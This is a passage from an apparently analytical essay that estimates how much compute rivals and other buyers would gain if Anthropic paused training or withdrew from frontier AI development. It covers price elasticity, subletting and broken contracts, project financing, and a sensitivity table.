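Epoch AI's estimates imply that the five largest US developers used between 38% and 51% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. This example assumes 45%, or 7.2 million H100e, of which Anthropic used 7.5 percentage points and the other four used 37.5. Everyone else used the remaining 55%. If all remaining buyers expand in proportion to what they already use, the four rivals take 37.5 / 92.5, or about 40%, of the compute Anthropic releases.

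| | Rivals take none | Rivals take a proportional share | Rivals take all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' gain (H100e) | 0 | 0.49 million | 1.2 million |
| Other users' gain (H100e) | 1.2 million | 0.71 million | 0 |
| Fall in frontier developers' total | 17% | 10% | 0 |
| Rivals' head start in compute | None | 26 days | 61 days |

If one developer withdraws and its compute is shared proportionally, the frontier developers' total compute falls by about 60% of the amount released. If rivals take all of it, the total stays the same and a different set of companies uses it.

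The last row assumes that rivals' compute would otherwise triple every year. If it quadrupled, taking over all of the developer's compute would give them a head start of 48 days. That could matter in a close race. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic will probably have a lead of less than a month to use for a pause. But a month's lead in model quality is not the same as a month's growth in compute, since developers also need ideas, data and staff to turn chips into better models.

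If Anthropic's customers moved to its rivals, the rivals could not use all their new chips for research. Going by its spending in the first half of 2026, Anthropic used about 27% of its compute to serve customers, which would be about 0.32 million H100e. If all those customers moved to the four rivals and needed the same amount of compute there, a proportional share of the released compute would leave the rivals only 0.16 million extra H100e for research. If the rivals took none of the released compute, they would have to move chips from research to serving customers, or turn customers away.

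#### Why the share may not be proportional

The 40% figure assumes that rivals and other buyers respond equally to a lower price. If rivals' elasticity were 0.5 and everyone else's were 1.5, rivals would take 18% of the released compute. If the values were reversed, they would take 68%.

Small companies could plausibly respond more to cheaper chips than frontier developers would, because many of them earn little on each token and lower prices would make new work profitable. But frontier developers were rationing their customers' usage in 2026 and wanted more compute even at high prices. They can also sign for a whole cluster at once, which suppliers and lenders prefer.

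Recent contracts suggest that rivals would take a much larger share. OpenAI and Meta account for 89% of the value of the computing contracts that AIStockWire counted in November 2026, excluding Anthropic's. If buyers took released compute in proportion to those contracts, hardly any would reach small companies. The tally overstates the rivals' share because it includes capacity for future years and probably misses many small rentals. But contracts for new capacity are probably a better guide than existing use to who would take a large block. SpaceX, the only frontier developer known to have given up a large working cluster, rented it to a rival.

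An owner that refused to rent Anthropic's old clusters to rivals would only partly keep the compute from them. Suppose several hundred small companies moved into the clusters and gave up chips they were renting elsewhere. Rivals could then rent those chips to run their models, and keep more of their own closely linked chips for training. The refusal would keep more compute from rivals if the small companies had not been renting chips before, or if they kept the ones they had.

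### If training stops but serving continues

A developer that stopped training could keep selling its existing models. If Anthropic had kept the 27% of its compute that served customers and released the other 73%, it would have freed about 0.88 million H100e, or 5.5% of the world total at the end of 2025. The industry would have added the same amount in 18 days. The price would have fallen by 5.5% if *e* is 1, or by 11% if *e* is 0.5.

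Rivals that took 40% of this compute would gain about 0.35 million H100e. They could use all of it for research because they would have no sudden wave of new customers to serve. That is about twice what they would have left for research if Anthropic closed and all its customers moved to them. In the short term, rivals' research could therefore speed up more if Anthropic withdrew but kept serving customers than if it closed. Over a longer period, rivals would gain more from a closure because they would also earn revenue from Anthropic's customers.

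If Anthropic instead used its training chips to serve more customers, it would release no compute. Rivals that lost customers to Anthropic would need fewer chips for inference and could move some to research, so even this withdrawal could help them indirectly. But the lost revenue would make it harder for them to pay for their next clusters.

A short pause would probably release very little compute. OpenAI paused its model training after a security breach in 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A developer that expects to resume training soon has good reason to keep its chips, because it would struggle to replace tens of thousands of them at short notice.

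The same applies to the conditional pause that Irving proposes. A developer can credibly threaten to resume only if it still has the compute, so it would have to keep its contracts or sublet the capacity on terms that let it take the chips back, as SpaceX did. The worry that a lone pause hands compute to rivals is therefore much weaker for a conditional pause than for a permanent withdrawal.

Keeping that option would be expensive. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for the year from October 2026. If research still accounted for 73% of its compute costs, a three-month pause would free about $13 billion of capacity. Anthropic could use part of it for safety research and for customers who had been hitting their usage limits, but the rest would sit idle.

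### If contracts are kept, resold or broken

#### Kept

If Anthropic withdrew permanently but kept its contracts and left the chips idle, neither rivals nor small companies would gain any of that compute. Frontier compute would fall by the full amount, just as it would if all the chips went to users other than rivals. Existing chips would not become cheaper, but other buyers would find it easier to rent chips that came online later because Anthropic would no longer be competing for them.

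The company would also find it hard to keep a cluster idle. Shareholders would see it paying for chips that others wanted to rent, and its suppliers might offer to release it from the contract so they could charge someone else more.

#### Resold

If its contracts allowed subletting, Anthropic could sublet the capacity it had used for research. At the end of 2026 this might be 3.5 million H100e, costing about $52 billion a year. The losses below assume that Anthropic had been paying the market price. If the released chips lowered the price across all running compute and *e* is 1, the price would fall by about 7% and Anthropic would lose $4 billion a year on the subletting. If it could sublet only in the narrow rental market and *e* is 0.5, the price would fall by 60% and it would lose $31 billion a year.

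Even if Anthropic had withdrawn for safety reasons, losses on this scale would tempt it to rent its computing capacity to its rivals, since they are the buyers most able to keep the price up.

#### Broken

If Anthropic broke its contracts or negotiated its way out of them, its suppliers would choose the next users, and a single supplier's decision could change the result considerably. At the end of 2025, Amazon's campus in Indiana provided about 0.5 million H100e, more than two-fifths of Anthropic's compute. Suppose the other 0.7 million went to all buyers in proportion, so that rivals took 40% of it.

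- If Amazon rented the Indiana chips only to ordinary cloud customers, rivals would get 24% of everything that Anthropic had released.
- If Amazon rented the Indiana chips to OpenAI, rivals would get 65%.

OpenAI already has a large contract with Amazon, so the second outcome is realistic. It would take some engineering work, since the campus runs on Amazon's Trainium chips. Google could give its own developers the TPUs it had rented to Anthropic, which would raise the rivals' share further.

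### If planned projects lose their financing

Half of what Anthropic has promised to pay is for leases that had not yet started, so a withdrawal could reduce future supply as well as free up existing chips.

Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's warnings with its expansion. On 10 June, Amodei renewed his argument that governments should be able to block AI systems too dangerous to build. The same day, a group including Apollo, Blackstone and Broadcom announced the financing for Anthropic's leased Google chips. If a gigawatt of those chips delivered as much computing power as a gigawatt of Nvidia's GB200s, it would provide about 1.2 million H100e, as much as Anthropic was using in total at the end of 2025.

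The lenders pay out the money in stages, so they would have good reason to stop if Anthropic withdrew halfway through, unless another company took over the lease. The remaining chips might still get made, because Google or another TPU customer could order them. The project would then lose its financing without the world losing much compute.

For a larger example, suppose world compute was due to triple in 2027, from 48 million to 144 million H100e, and Anthropic's was due to quadruple, from 4.8 million to 19.2 million. Anthropic would account for 14.4 million of the 96 million added that year, or 15%. If that 14.4 million were cancelled and nobody else built any of it, the world would reach 144 million about 35 days late.

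Cancelled projects would slow the growth of computing capacity more if they made lenders unwilling to finance projects for other customers. If world capacity only doubled in 2027 as a result, it would end the year at 96 million H100e instead of 144 million, a shortfall of ten times Anthropic's compute at the start of that year. Such a slowdown is unlikely to follow from one company's decision while other developers want more chips. It is more likely if the company withdraws because the whole industry is earning less than investors expected.

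Lower rents would discourage some construction even without a panic. The price formula above treats supply as fixed, which is reasonable for a few months but not for several years. If the elasticity of supply is 1 and *e* is also 1, a 7.5% withdrawal lowers the price by 3.8% instead of 7.5%. World capacity ends up 3.8% smaller than it would have been, because suppliers don't build some of the data centres they would have built at the old price. Other users therefore gain only about half of the capacity Anthropic had been using.

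### Which assumption changes the answer most

The size of the market affects the estimates of price and time the most. If the market is only a fifth of all running compute, the price falls five times as much when *e* is 1, and growth takes more than four times as long to add the same amount of compute. Changing *e* from 1 to 0.5 only about doubles the fall in price in the whole market, and doesn't affect the time.

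The change in frontier compute depends most on the share of the released capacity that rivals are assumed to take. The table changes one assumption at a time from a base case in which Anthropic releases 1.2 million H100e and all buyers expand in proportion, which reduces frontier compute by 0.71 million H100e.

| Assumption changed | Low and high values | Fall in frontier compute (million H100e) |
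|---|---|---|
| Share of released compute that rivals take | None; all | 1.20; 0 |
| Rivals' price sensitivity compared with other buyers' | A third; three times | 0.98; 0.38 |
| Anthropic's compute | 0.84 million; 1.72 million | 0.49; 1.06 |
| Five frontier developers' share of world compute | 38%; 51% | 0.80; 0.64 |

A cap on how much one customer may rent, a guarantor's right to take over a lease, or Amazon's choice of tenant could change the result more than moving from one end of the 90% range for Anthropic's compute to the other. Knowing the terms on which Anthropic could pass on its chips would therefore help more than better estimates of how much compute it has.

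The political claim could matter more than all of these if it proved right. Axios quotes Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that "we must coordinate to slow down". If OpenAI followed Anthropic and gave up all its compute, together they would release about 2.9 million H100e, or 18% of the world total at the end of 2025. If this compute were shared proportionally, the three remaining frontier developers would take a third of it, and frontier compute would fall by about 2 million H100e, nearly three times as much as after Anthropic's withdrawal alone. If those three took all of it, their compute would rise by about two-thirds and the frontier total would not fall.
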